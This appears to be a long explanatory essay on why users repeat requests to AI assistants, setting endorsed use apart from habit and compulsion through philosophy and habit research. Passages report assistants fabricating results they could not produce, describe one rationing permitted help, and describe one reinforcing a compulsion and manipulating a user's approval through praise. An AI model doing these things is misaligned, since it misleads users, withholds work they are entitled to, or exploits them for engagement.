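# Why users repeat requests to AI assistants: telling endorsed use from habit and compulsion

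## Why might someone make the same request again and again?

People often repeat the same kind of request to an AI assistant. Some do so because they value what they get, some because a time of day or a place prompts the request, and some because they feel an urge to ask that they would rather not have. Philosophers, psychologists and clinicians studied these causes in other behaviour long before chatbots existed. The causes now matter in practice to developers because some newer assistants record users' requests and infer from them what the users want.

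Three people might each ask an assistant, at eleven every night, whether anything is wrong with an email they sent that day. Each asks twice, making sixty requests in thirty nights. Ana is improving her English for work. She reads the corrections, rewrites the email for practice and asks about the new version, and she values the lesson. Ben started with the same aim and routine, but now he asks because it is eleven o'clock, and he hardly reads the answers. Cara writes good English but fears she has offended someone. When the assistant replies that the email is fine, she feels relieved for about ten minutes. Then the fear returns and she asks again, although she wishes she could stop.

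All three show recurrence, meaning that the same user makes the same kind of request on many occasions. Ana's is endorsed recurrence because she approves of the repetition on reflection, whatever sets it off. Endorsement is a person's approval, on calm and informed reflection, of being moved by a given desire, so enjoying the answer is not enough. Ben's is habitual recurrence, in which a familiar cue, such as a time, a place, a mood or whatever he was doing just before, sets off the request with little deliberation. Cara's is compulsive recurrence, which is driven by an urge she finds hard to resist and persists despite harm or the wish to stop.

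The labels can overlap. "Habitual" and "compulsive" describe what causes the request, while "endorsed" describes what the person thinks of being moved in that way, which the cause does not determine. Suppose a friend asks Ben about his nightly check at a quiet moment. He might say that it takes a minute, that it once caught an embarrassing mistake and that he is glad not to have to think about it. In that case he endorses his habit. He might equally be surprised that he still does it, and his sixty requests would be the same either way. A person can in principle endorse even a compulsion, like the willing addict imagined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, though Cara plainly does not endorse hers.

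### Ordinary reasons for repeating a request

Much repetition has more ordinary causes than habit or compulsion, and an observer should rule these out first. The same need may simply recur, as when someone has a new email to write each day or checks the weather every morning. Sanderson and Dumais (2007), in *Examining repetition in user search behavior*, found queries that people seemed to send to a search engine regularly to follow something that changes, such as a lottery.

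People sometimes repeat a request because the first answer failed. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of users' messages retried an earlier request with a correction or clarification, and another 4.8% repeated the same prompt with nothing new. Trying again can be sensible. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) advises users whose conversation has gone badly to open a new one and give the same information again, since the second run may go much better.

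Other users repeat a request that the assistant cannot fulfil. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined programming conversations in WildChat, where the assistant could neither browse the web nor run code. They found 450 conversations in which a prompt assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The assistant refused outright in only a minority of these, and in some it made up a result. A user who never learns that the assistant can't do the task has good reason to ask again.

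People also repeat requests because they forget. In *Information Re-Retrieval* (2007), Teevan, Adar and colleagues asked 119 volunteers to recall a search query they had recently typed. Most replied within three hours, and 30% of the volunteers got their own words wrong. Finding an earlier answer is harder still with chatbots, because the same prompt can bring a different reply. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (2024) describes a user who wants to return to an old thread, retypes the earlier prompt, fails to get the earlier answer and ends up scrolling through his history. Because replies vary, users may also repeat a prompt on purpose to see whether the answers agree.

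The time between a request and its repeat gives some hint of the reason for repeating it. In *Same Query*, Leveling and Jones studied logs from The European Library, an online search service. Within a single session, the most common follow-up to a query was the identical query (8,942 of 19,788 cases, or 45%), even excluding repeats caused by paging through results. They suggest that these users have often changed a setting, or have learned something from the first results and now expect different ones, whereas a person who repeats a query the next day usually wants the old result back. The Yahoo logs that Teevan and colleagues studied fit this reading. An exact repeat led to a click on a familiar result 87% of the time overall, but only 64% of the time when it came within an hour. Cara is an exception, because she repeats herself within ten minutes and wants to hear the same thing.

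### How often people repeat themselves

The classic count of repeated queries comes from a Yahoo study of 114 people and 13,060 queries over a year. The researchers merged identical queries less than thirty minutes apart to exclude page refreshes. Even so, 33% of queries exactly matched one that the same person had typed at another time, but only 7% came from more than one person. Many of the repeats were made to reach a known site, such as a bank or a mail service, and the researchers took these to be part of daily life.

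Sanderson and Dumais had a much larger sample, 324,000 users and 3.3 million queries over three months of 2006, and got a figure of just over 50%. They thought the difference arose because they did not merge close repeats. They also found that people tend to repeat a query at the same time of day, and that this daily rhythm is stronger than the rhythm of their searching in general. Television schedules explained a few cases, and the researchers guessed that working hours and school hours explained others, but they left the cause open. Asking about an email every night at eleven would fit this pattern.

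There is less data on repeated requests to chatbots. In *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied 20 regular ChatGPT users, all from universities, to find out how much computing a service could save by storing old answers. Each participant ran a script on their own computer that compared their queries with one another. Across some 27,000 queries and an average of 332 days, 31% of a participant's queries closely resembled an earlier one by the same participant. This is close to the Yahoo figure, but probably by coincidence, since the script matched meaning and the Yahoo study matched exact wording. Participants shared only this percentage, their total number of queries and the days since their first query, so the result doesn't show whether a typical repeat came after two minutes or two months.

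Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 2,032 long-term WildChat users through 59,017 sessions and grouped each person's opening requests by similarity. The number of distinct request types grew by about 0.645 per session. We can infer that roughly 35 in 100 sessions opened with a request close to an earlier one, though the exact share depends on how alike two requests must be to count as one type. The growth was almost perfectly linear, which suggests that the average user kept repeating requests at about the same rate instead of settling into fewer and fewer of them.

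Both figures come from people who aren't typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users resemble Copilot's most active users far more than its typical ones. So "about a third" is a fair first guess for frequent users, but not much more than that. Neither chatbot count sorts repeats by cause, and Teevan and colleagues acknowledged that their own method, log analysis, gives "no insight into underlying motivation".

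### From a steady want to a valued one

Designers of AI assistants have to interpret repeated requests, and they often treat a want that stays stable over many occasions as a sign of what the person really values. This is partly reasonable. A single request may be a whim, a slip or a test of what the program can do, but sixty requests for the same thing are unlikely to be any of these.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, turn the idea into a score. They worked from two months of phone records from 91 people. For each new request, their method measures how similar it is in meaning to the closest earlier ones, and how much the time and the setting varied between them. The variation in time is an entropy, a standard measure of spread:

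$$\Delta H_t = -\frac{\sum p(\Delta h)\,\log_2 p(\Delta h)}{\log_2(\text{number of hours})}$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the difference in hours between the new request and an earlier one, and $p(\Delta h)$ is the share of earlier requests with that difference. Frequent and consistent requests become candidate "preferences", and the most regular become "routines", which the assistant should offer to carry out before the user asks. Human annotators then check the candidates against the same records.

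For Ana, Ben and Cara, every difference is zero, since even Cara's second request falls within the same hour. With a single value at probability 1, the entropy is 0, the steadiest result possible, and if their wording is similar, their overall scores will be too. By this measure, all three have a routine worth anticipating. That conclusion does little harm for much of what the researchers found in the phone records, such as setting alarms and checking the weather, but it would be a poor one for Cara.

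Other systems make a similar inference with varying care. Jin and colleagues summarise each user's long-term history as a "persona" and train a model to prefer answers that suit it. *TiMem* (2026), a memory system for conversational assistants, includes instructions to list user preferences "identified from repeated choices", but to omit any whose reason is a guess or lacks a supporting quotation from the dialogue. This is a safeguard, at least for users who say why they are asking.

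The weak point is that habits and compulsions are stable too. Write $P(n \mid E)$ for the probability of seeing $n$ requests from someone who endorses the repetition, and $P(n \mid C)$ for the probability of seeing them from someone under a compulsion that they do not endorse. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(E \mid n)}{P(C \mid n)} = \frac{P(n \mid E)}{P(n \mid C)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(C)}$$

If an Ana is as likely as a Cara to make sixty requests a month, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the count does not change the odds. At much higher counts the fraction might well fall below 1, so that more repetition would be evidence against endorsement. Stability over time does not help to tell them apart either. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked about 12,000 Copilot users over six months of 2024 and called their habits "overwhelmingly sticky"; the number of different purposes and subjects that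 a user brought to the assistant shrank by 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their use. These people may have found what served them best, or they may have just stopped looking.

*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) partly separates repetition from approval. It uses histories for 114 invented users to test whether memory systems can infer a user's standing choices and apply them in the right circumstances. It lists "user endorsement" as a separate condition, so that a suggestion from the assistant does not count as a preference just because it appears in the history. But endorsement here means only that the user took up the suggestion, which is much less than approving of it on reflection. Cara would meet this condition every night, when she takes up the assistant's reassurance. The best of eight memory methods chose correctly 33.61% of the time, compared with 25% for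 guessing.

An assistant that relies on the count alone can make two mistakes. It may treat Ana like Cara, and ration her corrections or ask her every evening whether she is anxious. Ana then loses a lesson she chose and uses, and has to justify an ordinary part of her working life to software. Or it may treat Cara like Ana and answer quickly and warmly. With a routine feature switched on, it may offer the check at eleven before she types anything. Cara gets ten more minutes of relief and another evening of the checking she wants to stop, while her sixty requests add as much as Ana's to the product's engagement, the measured use that companies track. Which mistake does more harm depends partly on how badly off Cara is, and on how many users are like Ana for every one like Cara.

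## When is a repeated desire the person's own?

Cara wants to ask about her email, in the sense that she has the desire and acts on it. She would also say that something in her makes her ask, and that she would gladly be rid of it. Philosophers have long tried to explain how both can be true. The best-known attempt is Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Gary Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982), alongside his own criticism of it.

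### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat, sleep or ask about an email. People usually have several at once. Frankfurt uses *will* to mean the one that moves a person to act. If Cara wants both to ask and to go to bed, and she asks, the desire to ask is her will that night.

A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, and it need not include wanting to act on that desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to learn what it is like, but doesn't want to take any. A second-order volition is stronger, because you want a particular desire to move you to act. Ana, for example, wants her wish to write better English to be what sends her to the assistant at eleven, and it is. Frankfurt thinks that having such volitions is what makes someone a person, and that a person's will is free when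 she is free to have the will she wants.

He then describes three people with the same drug addiction. The addiction has the same physical basis in all three, and they always give in to it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be stronger. He can therefore say without contradiction that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the desire is literally his. Cara is in the same position. She wants to ask and also wants not to ask, but she wants the desire not to ask to be stronger.

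The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may plan cleverly how to get the drug and even feel torn about taking it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults can sometimes act wantonly. Ben may be a wanton about his nightly check until his friend mentions it. If so, the view he gives his friend is one he forms on the spot. But asking with so little thought doesn't prove that he is a wanton. Frankfurt points out that some people, when they want to be kind, are kind without any forethought or effort.

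The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade he would try to restore it. A hypothetical fourth user, Dan, has an urge to have his emails checked that is as strong as Cara's, and he loses an hour's sleep a night to it. Dan thinks the urge makes him a careful correspondent, and if it weakened he would set an alarm to remind himself to ask. On Frankfurt's analysis, Dan's will is not free, because the urge would move him to ask whether or not he wanted it to. But he does want it to, so he has made it his own, and he asks "freely and of his own free will".

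Dan welcomes an urge as irresistible as the one Cara hates, so evidence that a desire is compulsive doesn't settle whether the person endorses it. But an imagined case can only show that someone like Dan is possible, and there may be very few people like him. Some signs of compulsion are also evidence about endorsement. For example, someone who has tried four times to stop probably doesn't want to be doing it.

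Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. Endorsement is stricter because it requires calm and informed reflection, and the objections to Frankfurt support this stricter standard.

### Are addicts compelled at all?

Frankfurt stipulates that his addicts cannot resist. This view of addiction is fairly recent. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, note that people in the classical world thought alcoholics were just too fond of wine, and that the idea of compulsion took hold only in the eighteenth century. Some researchers now want to abandon the idea of compulsion.

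One of them is the psychologist Gene Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, who relies on a survey of more than 42,000 Americans. Interviewers asked everyone who had ever met the criteria for dependence on a drug about its course over time. Each year, about the same proportion of those still dependent recovered, however long they had been dependent. The fraction still dependent after $t$ years is therefore roughly

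$$F(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the time by which half have recovered. It was 4 years for cocaine, 6 for marijuana and 16 for alcohol. This works out at about 16% of the remaining cocaine addicts recovering each year, and about 4% of the remaining alcoholics. Most addicts quit without professional help, and their reasons are ordinary ones, such as money, fear of the law and the respect of their children. Heyman concludes that addicts choose, though they choose badly, because a drug can be the best option for the next hour and the worst for the next year. Cara's requests fit this description: each buys ten minutes of relief, and together they make a bad month.

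However, recovery rates over years can't show that a given person could have resisted on a given night. The philosopher Hanna Pickard (2024) examines the craving itself in *Craving for drugs*, starting from an argument Watson made in 1999. If you try your hardest to move a slab of stone and fail, you learn that you can't move it. But Watson argued that nobody can try their hardest against their own desire, because part of them wants to give in to it, so we could never establish in this way that a desire is irresistible. Pickard thinks this test is too narrow because it leaves out rats, which don't try to resist their desires but supply much of the evidence about addiction. She proposes instead that an irresistible desire would have to produce the behaviour whatever the consequences, and that the desire, rather than a habit, would have to explain why the behaviour persists. She still shares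 Watson's scepticism about irresistible desires.

Other philosophers think these arguments leave room for some compulsion. Pickard has also argued that either drug-seeking is not an action or the addict can resist it. Di Nucci, in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Agency*, replies that an addict might be able to choose between two routes to the dealer and still be unable to stay at home. Similarly, Cara can choose how to word her question but may be unable to stop herself asking it. Krieger, in *Torturous Withdrawal*, argues that the emotional pain of withdrawal compels much addictive behaviour, and that pain sounds much like the fear that comes back to Cara after ten minutes. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* grants that addiction is never compulsive in Aristotle's sense, in which the person contributes nothing, as when wind carries someone off. It defends a weaker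 "motivational compulsion", based on a kind of wanting that can grow even when pleasure does not.

Cara may not be comparable to a drug addict in any case. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* takes obsessive-compulsive disorder as the prototype of compulsion. People with this disorder repeat an action, such as washing their hands, even though they consciously want to do otherwise, and when they resist, their anxiety rises until they can't bear it. The paper distinguishes this from what addiction researchers usually mean by "compulsive". So even if Heyman and Pickard are right about drugs, their conclusions may not apply to someone who asks in order to ease a fear.

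The dispute over whether addiction is compulsion or choice matters less to the case of the unwilling addict than one might expect. If he could resist with enough effort, he has a weak will rather than being Frankfurt's "helpless bystander", and we might hold him more responsible. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, think the compulsion and choice views each get something right but are both mistaken. Whichever view is right, the addict still wants his desire to refrain to win. When he gives in, that shows which desire was stronger, not that he approves of it.

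The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue that addicts are as autonomous (self-governing) as anyone else, since people in general make choices they regret, sometimes repeatedly. *Pleasure and Addiction* replies that dissatisfaction and repeated failed attempts to quit are reasons to doubt an addict's autonomy. Whichever side is right about autonomy, the failed attempts are good evidence that the addict does not endorse his drug use. Dan's case would still count as compulsion even if no desire is strictly irresistible, because a compulsion need only be hard to resist.

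### Why a second desire should settle anything

Cara wants to resist her desire to ask. But this is just one more desire, and it isn't obvious why it should count as her own view when the desire to ask doesn't. Watson raised this problem in "Free Agency" (1975), writing that adding second-order volitions to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". A person might be a wanton about her second-order desires too, not caring which of them wins. If a third-order desire has to settle the matter, we can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end.

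Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He held that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary. If identifying with a desire just means refusing to consider any higher-order desires, it doesn't explain why the desire is hers. If the commitment is what matters, she could commit herself directly to a course of action, and the higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

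Watson himself distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make for a good and defensible life. An action is unfree when a desire independent of these values produces it. People deciding what to do usually start by asking what is worth doing rather than by surveying their desires, and their views about their desires follow from the answer. Ana, for instance, is content to act on her wish to improve her English because she thinks improving it is worthwhile.

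Watson also points out that an unwelcome desire can give someone a reason to act without making the act worthwhile. An unpleasant craving is a reason to get rid of the craving, which a person can do by satisfying it, but also, he suggests, by taking tranquillisers or a cold shower. Likewise, Cara has a real reason to ask, because asking will stop her fear for ten minutes, but anything else that stopped the fear would work as well or better. Ana wants the lesson itself, so no substitute would do as well for her.

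Frankfurt revised his answer twice. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and is confident that further checks would give the same result can stop without being arbitrary. Cara lacks this confidence about her emails. By 1992, in "The Faintest Passion", he was relying on satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. Satisfaction ends the regress because it is just the lack of any inclination to change things, not another desire that needs backing. But exhaustion and depression can also leave someone without that inclination. If Cara stopped struggling after a year because she had lost hope, it would be odd to say that she had come to endorse her requests.

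Michael Bratman bases a desire's authority on how people plan their lives. In his account, a self-governing policy is a standing intention to give certain desires weight in one's decisions, or to give them none. Cara might adopt the policy of never treating her fear of having offended someone as a reason to check. The policy counts as her own because it connects her actions over months, which would otherwise be a series of impulses. This approach suits repeated requests better than judging each one separately. But *Personal Autonomy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) points out that people also govern themselves when they drop a policy, so breaking one doesn't prove that a force other than the person's own will has taken over.

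According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any attitude will end the regress, because people can distance themselves from every desire, judgement and plan they have. The desire to govern oneself seems to be the one exception, but if it motivates everything a person does, it can't be used to distinguish the actions she governs from those she doesn't. This is a serious gap in the theory of autonomy, but it matters less for deciding whether Cara endorses her requests, because her values, policies and second-order volitions all count against them, and she is far from satisfied. The theories would give different answers only about people in whom these attitudes conflict.

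### When someone else has produced the approval

Watson also asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to love their place in it. They meet Frankfurt's conditions because they have the desires they want to have and act on them, but to many readers they seem the opposite of free. Something similar could happen to Dan on a small scale. If the assistant has praised him every night for a year for being conscientious, and this is why he thinks well of his checking, then his approval is partly a product of the checking itself.

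In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else has deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says that both people may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on. A desire can therefore be fully the addict's own even if another person helped produce it.

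Other philosophers think that a desire's history matters. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) counts John Christman and Alfred Mele among those who consider how people come to their attitudes as well as how the attitudes fit together. Roughly, Christman's condition is that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted had she attended to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect and she wasn't deceiving herself. By this test, the desire would be Dan's if he learned about the year of praise and didn't mind, but not if he felt that the assistant had manipulated him.

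Mele compares two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann has come to value hard work above all else through years of her own choices. Beth was more easygoing until brainwashers working for her dean gave her Ann's values overnight. They now have the same attitudes, yet only Ann seems to govern herself. Mele concludes that values are not autonomously a person's own if someone instilled them by bypassing her capacity to assess them and she cannot practically shed them.

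Neither condition draws a sharp line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is very hard to say which influences spoil a person's reasoning without relying on the idea of autonomy we were trying to explain. Parents, teachers and advertisers all shape what people approve of. Still, Christman's version is of some practical use, because it depends on what the person would think if she knew how she came to want something, and one can at least try to find that out.

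### The verdict at eleven and the verdict at breakfast

If a friend asks Cara at five to eleven whether she approves of checking her email to her manager, she may say yes and mean it, because she thinks anyone would want to be sure, but at breakfast she would say no. Watson had already noted that a desire can affect a person's judgement while it lasts, and that she may regret its influence when she is calm. Richard Holton calls one form of this "judgement-shift", in which a person revises a resolution too hastily because of the considerations it was meant to withstand.

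Neil Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, uses judgement-shift to explain why people who have sincerely given up a drug go back to it. Many lapses take hours or days of preparation, in which the person finds money, invents a story for the family and seeks out a dealer. A sudden impulse explains these lapses less well than it might explain accepting a drink from a friend. Addicts also respond to prices, and alcoholics do so even after a first drink. Levy infers that these people are acting on their judgement, which for the moment is that taking the drug is best.

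Levy describes how the change can come in small steps. A woman who has given up a drug meets a friend with whom she used to take it. She thinks it would be fun to spend the evening together, without realising that the friend appeals to her partly because of the association with the drug. The friend takes her to one of their old haunts, where she encounters more reminders and finally concludes that just this once won't hurt. On Levy's account, each reminder sets off a signal in the brain's dopamine system that things are better than expected, and her beliefs change to fit. Resolutions make this easier because they all have unstated exceptions. Nobody thinks a resolution to go jogging holds when the road is flooded, so she can easily persuade herself that tonight is an exception too.

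The brain mechanism is the least secure part of this. Levy reports evidence that reminders of drugs produce signals no larger than reminders of other rewards, in which case the shift in judgement may be the same as in ordinary weakness of will. His view is also in the minority, as *Addiction as a disorder of belief* acknowledges. Most theorists, including Holton and Berridge, think that addiction mainly involves a failure of the will, so addicts may take the drug while judging that they shouldn't. But we can decide when to look for endorsement without settling this dispute. If the urge changes Cara's judgement, her approval at eleven is an effect of the urge and only weak evidence that she endorses it. If it doesn't, she will disapprove both at eleven and at breakfast, so we lose nothing by waiting until breakfast to ask. A claim that someone endorses a desire should therefore specify when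 they endorse it and in what state of mind.

Cara is the same person at breakfast and at eleven, and calm people can be wrong, so we need a reason to favour her verdict at breakfast. Levy (2006), in *Autonomy and Addiction*, gives what seems the best one. He takes autonomy to consist in extended agency, the capacity to integrate one's life over time and pursue a single idea of what is good. Addicts do choose, but they can't fit their choices together in this way. Cara's calm verdict has the stronger claim because it lasts. Her wish to stop comes back every day, whereas her approval at eleven is gone by the morning and could not guide even a week.

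Even lasting approval of a desire might be a product of that desire. *An ethical defense of safer supply* reports Louis Charland's argument that an inflated concern for drugs displaces an addict's stable values, and that people addicted to heroin therefore cannot consent to being prescribed it. According to *Shades of grey*, he thought these "pathological values" affect their decisions whatever state they are in at the time. If Charland is right, Dan might approve of his repeated requests for years, and his approval might still be a symptom. Foddy and Savulescu reject this because they regard addictive desires as strong but otherwise normal desires for pleasure. If Dan admired careful correspondents long before he began asking, his approval probably isn't a product of the urge to ask.

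### When the calm verdict is only shame

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly doubts that reflection has any special authority to settle which motives are a person's own. She and Timothy Schroeder discuss Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave named Jim escape. Huck believes that he ought to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and thinks himself wicked for it. His considered judgement comes from the society that raised him, but his friendship with Jim, which stops him from acting on it, seems much more truly his. In their view, a motive belongs to a person to the extent that it is well integrated with her other beliefs and concerns, whether or not she approves of it.

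In a more ordinary case, Eve might ask an assistant every night for the next chapter of a romance. She looks forward to it all day, sleeps well and gives up nothing she would miss. But when her sister asks about it at a calm moment, Eve says it is a stupid habit and she ought to stop. By the standard of calm reflection, she does not endorse her requests. Even so, an assistant would probably be wrong to side with that judgment and ration her chapters.

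Watson has a partial reply. People can feel guilty because of their upbringing without holding the corresponding value, as when someone can't bring herself to divorce although she sees no justification for staying married. So we should ask Eve what is wrong with the stories. If she can't think of anything, her first answer expressed an inherited feeling rather than a judgement. This test won't work for everyone. Watson also describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. He could say what is wrong with them, and Huck could answer the same question about his own desire. In their cases Watson and Arpaly still disagree, and more careful questioning won't resolve this because they disagree about what a self is. The most we can say is that a calm "no" is weaker evidence when the person can't point to any harm and has no reason except shame.

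### A working test

These objections suggest the following test.

A person endorses a repeated request if, when they are calm and don't feel the urge to make it, they approve of acting on the desire that actually moves them to make it. For this approval to count, they must know roughly how often they make the request, what results from it and how they came to want it, and they must also be disposed to give the same answer in other calm moments.

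The words "the desire that actually moves them" matter because people can approve of an activity but not of their motive for it. Cara might well say it is good to check important emails, but she rejects checking them out of fear. If her friend asked only whether she found the assistant's answers useful, she could honestly say yes, and the friend would learn almost nothing about whether she endorses the desire that moves her to ask.

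Knowledge is required because people often don't know the downsides of their habits, or avoid finding out. Pickard, in *Denial in Addiction*, treats denial as central to explaining why people keep using drugs despite the consequences. Dan may approve of his nightly check because he thinks it takes five minutes. If he learned that it takes an hour and still approved, his approval would count for much more.

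Ana passes the test and Cara fails it. Dan passes if he still approves once he knows the facts about his sleep and the praise. Ben may neither pass nor fail, because he may have no settled view. He might say "I suppose it's fine" on Monday and "I should probably stop" on Thursday. There could be many people like Ben, since few have any reason to form an opinion about why they ask a chatbot the same thing every night. It would be a mistake to treat their lack of objection as endorsement or their lack of approval as rejection.

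The test gives no way to find out a person's verdict, which she may not know or may not want to share, and no way to choose between Eve's pleasure and her shame. It also sets no limits on what people may approve of. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts accounts of autonomy that allow any values a person accepts on her own with accounts that treat values clearly detrimental to her fulfilment as a sign that she lacks autonomy. The test follows the first approach. It can show that Dan endorses losing an hour's sleep every night to have his emails checked, but not that he is better off for it.

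## How does turning to an assistant become a habit?

Ben first asked the assistant for corrections because he wanted to improve his English, but now the time of day prompts him to ask. Psychologists largely agree about how a routine comes to depend on its setting, but disagree about whether the original goal ever stops influencing the behavior.

### From a reason to a cue

At first, Ben asks the assistant to check an email because he wants it to read well. He does this at the same desk each night, just after closing his inbox, and the answers please him. As he repeats the routine, his memory links asking with whatever is usually around him at the time. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, place these links in procedural memory, which also holds skills such as riding a bicycle, and note that the patterns behind them can arise unintentionally.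 Eventually, closing the inbox is enough to bring the check to mind, and Ben makes it without thinking about his English. Most people do something similar when they walk into a dark room and reach for the light switch, an example from Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*.

*The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on regular runners that gives some direct evidence for such links. Researchers showed the runners words for the places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly for them to notice. These words brought running to mind, but words for the runners' own goals did not.

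How much the reward matters is less clear. People form habits even when nobody pays or praises them, perhaps because they enjoy the activity itself, although older behaviourist theories held that no habit forms without a reward. *What Makes a Habit* (Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2026) still says that "relatively little is known" about what influences habit formation. An assistant at least gives Ben something within seconds every time he asks.

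Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, define habit as a process in which a cue triggers an impulse to act, and a stronger impulse can override it. Someone who always looks at their phone when it buzzes will probably feel a growing urge to look if they try not to, which makes it easy to mistake a habit for an addiction. The impulse remains hypothetical. According to *The Habit Impulse* (2026), most measures of habit record what people do and miss the preparation that is supposed to come first.

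### How long it takes

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy that they didn't already do. They were to do it every day for 84 days, with the same daily event as the cue each time. One might drink a bottle of water with lunch, for example, or run for fifteen minutes before dinner. On the study website they rated statements such as "I do without thinking", which gave a score for automaticity from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

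$$y = a - b\,e^{-cx}$$

Here $y$ is the score on day $x$, $a$ is the plateau that the score approaches, $b$ is how far below the plateau the person starts, and $c$ is how quickly the gap closes. The gap on day $x$ is $b\,e^{-cx}$, so the score reaches 95% of the plateau when this equals $0.05a$, which gives

$$x_{95} = \frac{1}{c}\,\ln\frac{20b}{a}$$

The median was 66 days, and individuals ranged from 18 to 254.

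The curve implies that early repetitions strengthen a habit the most. The median values were $a = 35$, $b = 30$ and $c = 0.042$. Someone with these values would start at 5 and reach about 26 after thirty days and about 33 after sixty, so the first month would add more than three times as much as the second. At that rate, Ben would be roughly three quarters of the way to his plateau after thirty nights. Missing a day lowered the next day's score by only 0.29 points on average, and the score recovered once the person resumed. So if Ben skips one night, that isn't evidence that he lacks a habit.

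The figure of 66 days is much less certain than its popularity suggests. The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, and the figure of 254 days is extrapolated from a study that lasted 84. In *The Shape of Habits*, de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues plan to repeat the study with 800 people in four countries. They object that Lally's team accepted plateaus as high as 49 on a scale that stops at 42. They also intend to test an S-shaped curve, in which the first repetitions strengthen the habit only slightly.

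In *Time to Form a Habit*, Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found only four studies, including Lally's, that reported how long a health habit took to form. The two medians were 59 and 66 days, but individuals took from 4 to 335 days. In one study, people took an average of 106 days to form a habit of stretching in the morning and 154 days to form one of stretching in the evening. In another, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. We therefore can't assume that Ben's checking has become automatic after any particular number of nights.

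### Making the result worthless

Lally's method depends on people noticing how automatic their own behaviour is. Animal researchers can't ask their subjects, so they test for habit with outcome devaluation, in which they make the reward worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. For example, after a rat learns to press a lever for food, the researchers feed it until it is full or pair the food with a toxin. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now press less, but after long training rats tend to keep pressing.

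In a similar experiment, Neal and colleagues gave each of 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, and showed them fifteen minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people got the same popcorn in a meeting room, where they watched music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked everyone how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema.

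People disliked the stale popcorn regardless of habit. In the cinema, those who rarely ate popcorn there ate about 30 percentage points less of a stale box than of a fresh one, but those with strong habits ate around 63% of the box either way. This effect of habit depended on the setting, since in the meeting room people with strong cinema habits ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

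The strong-habit group in the cinema ate about 10 points less when the popcorn was stale, but the sample was too small for Neal and colleagues to distinguish this difference from chance. So their study is better evidence that habit weakens the effect of taste than that habit removes it. They also measured habit strength with a single question about frequency.

In a second study, 89 people ate popcorn in the cinema from boxes with a handle that left only one hand free. As in the first study, habitual eaters who used their usual hand ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who used the other hand ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Using the other hand seems to have made them pay attention to whether they wanted the next handful.

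### When the setting changes

If a setting triggers a habit, a new setting should interrupt it. Wood and colleagues tested this on 115 students transferring to Texas A&M University. A month before and a month after the move, the students reported how often they exercised, watched television and read a newspaper, where and with whom they did each activity, and how much they intended to do it. The researchers scored habit strength by multiplying how often a student had done an activity at the old university by how stable the circumstances had been.

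Students with strong exercise habits kept them up if they still exercised in the same sort of place, such as at home or in a gym, and otherwise exercised less. Their intentions predicted exercise well if their circumstances had changed a lot, but if little had changed, those who intended to exercise more did not do so. Watching television followed a similar pattern. For reading newspapers, it mattered more whether other people were present and whether the student's roommates also read one.

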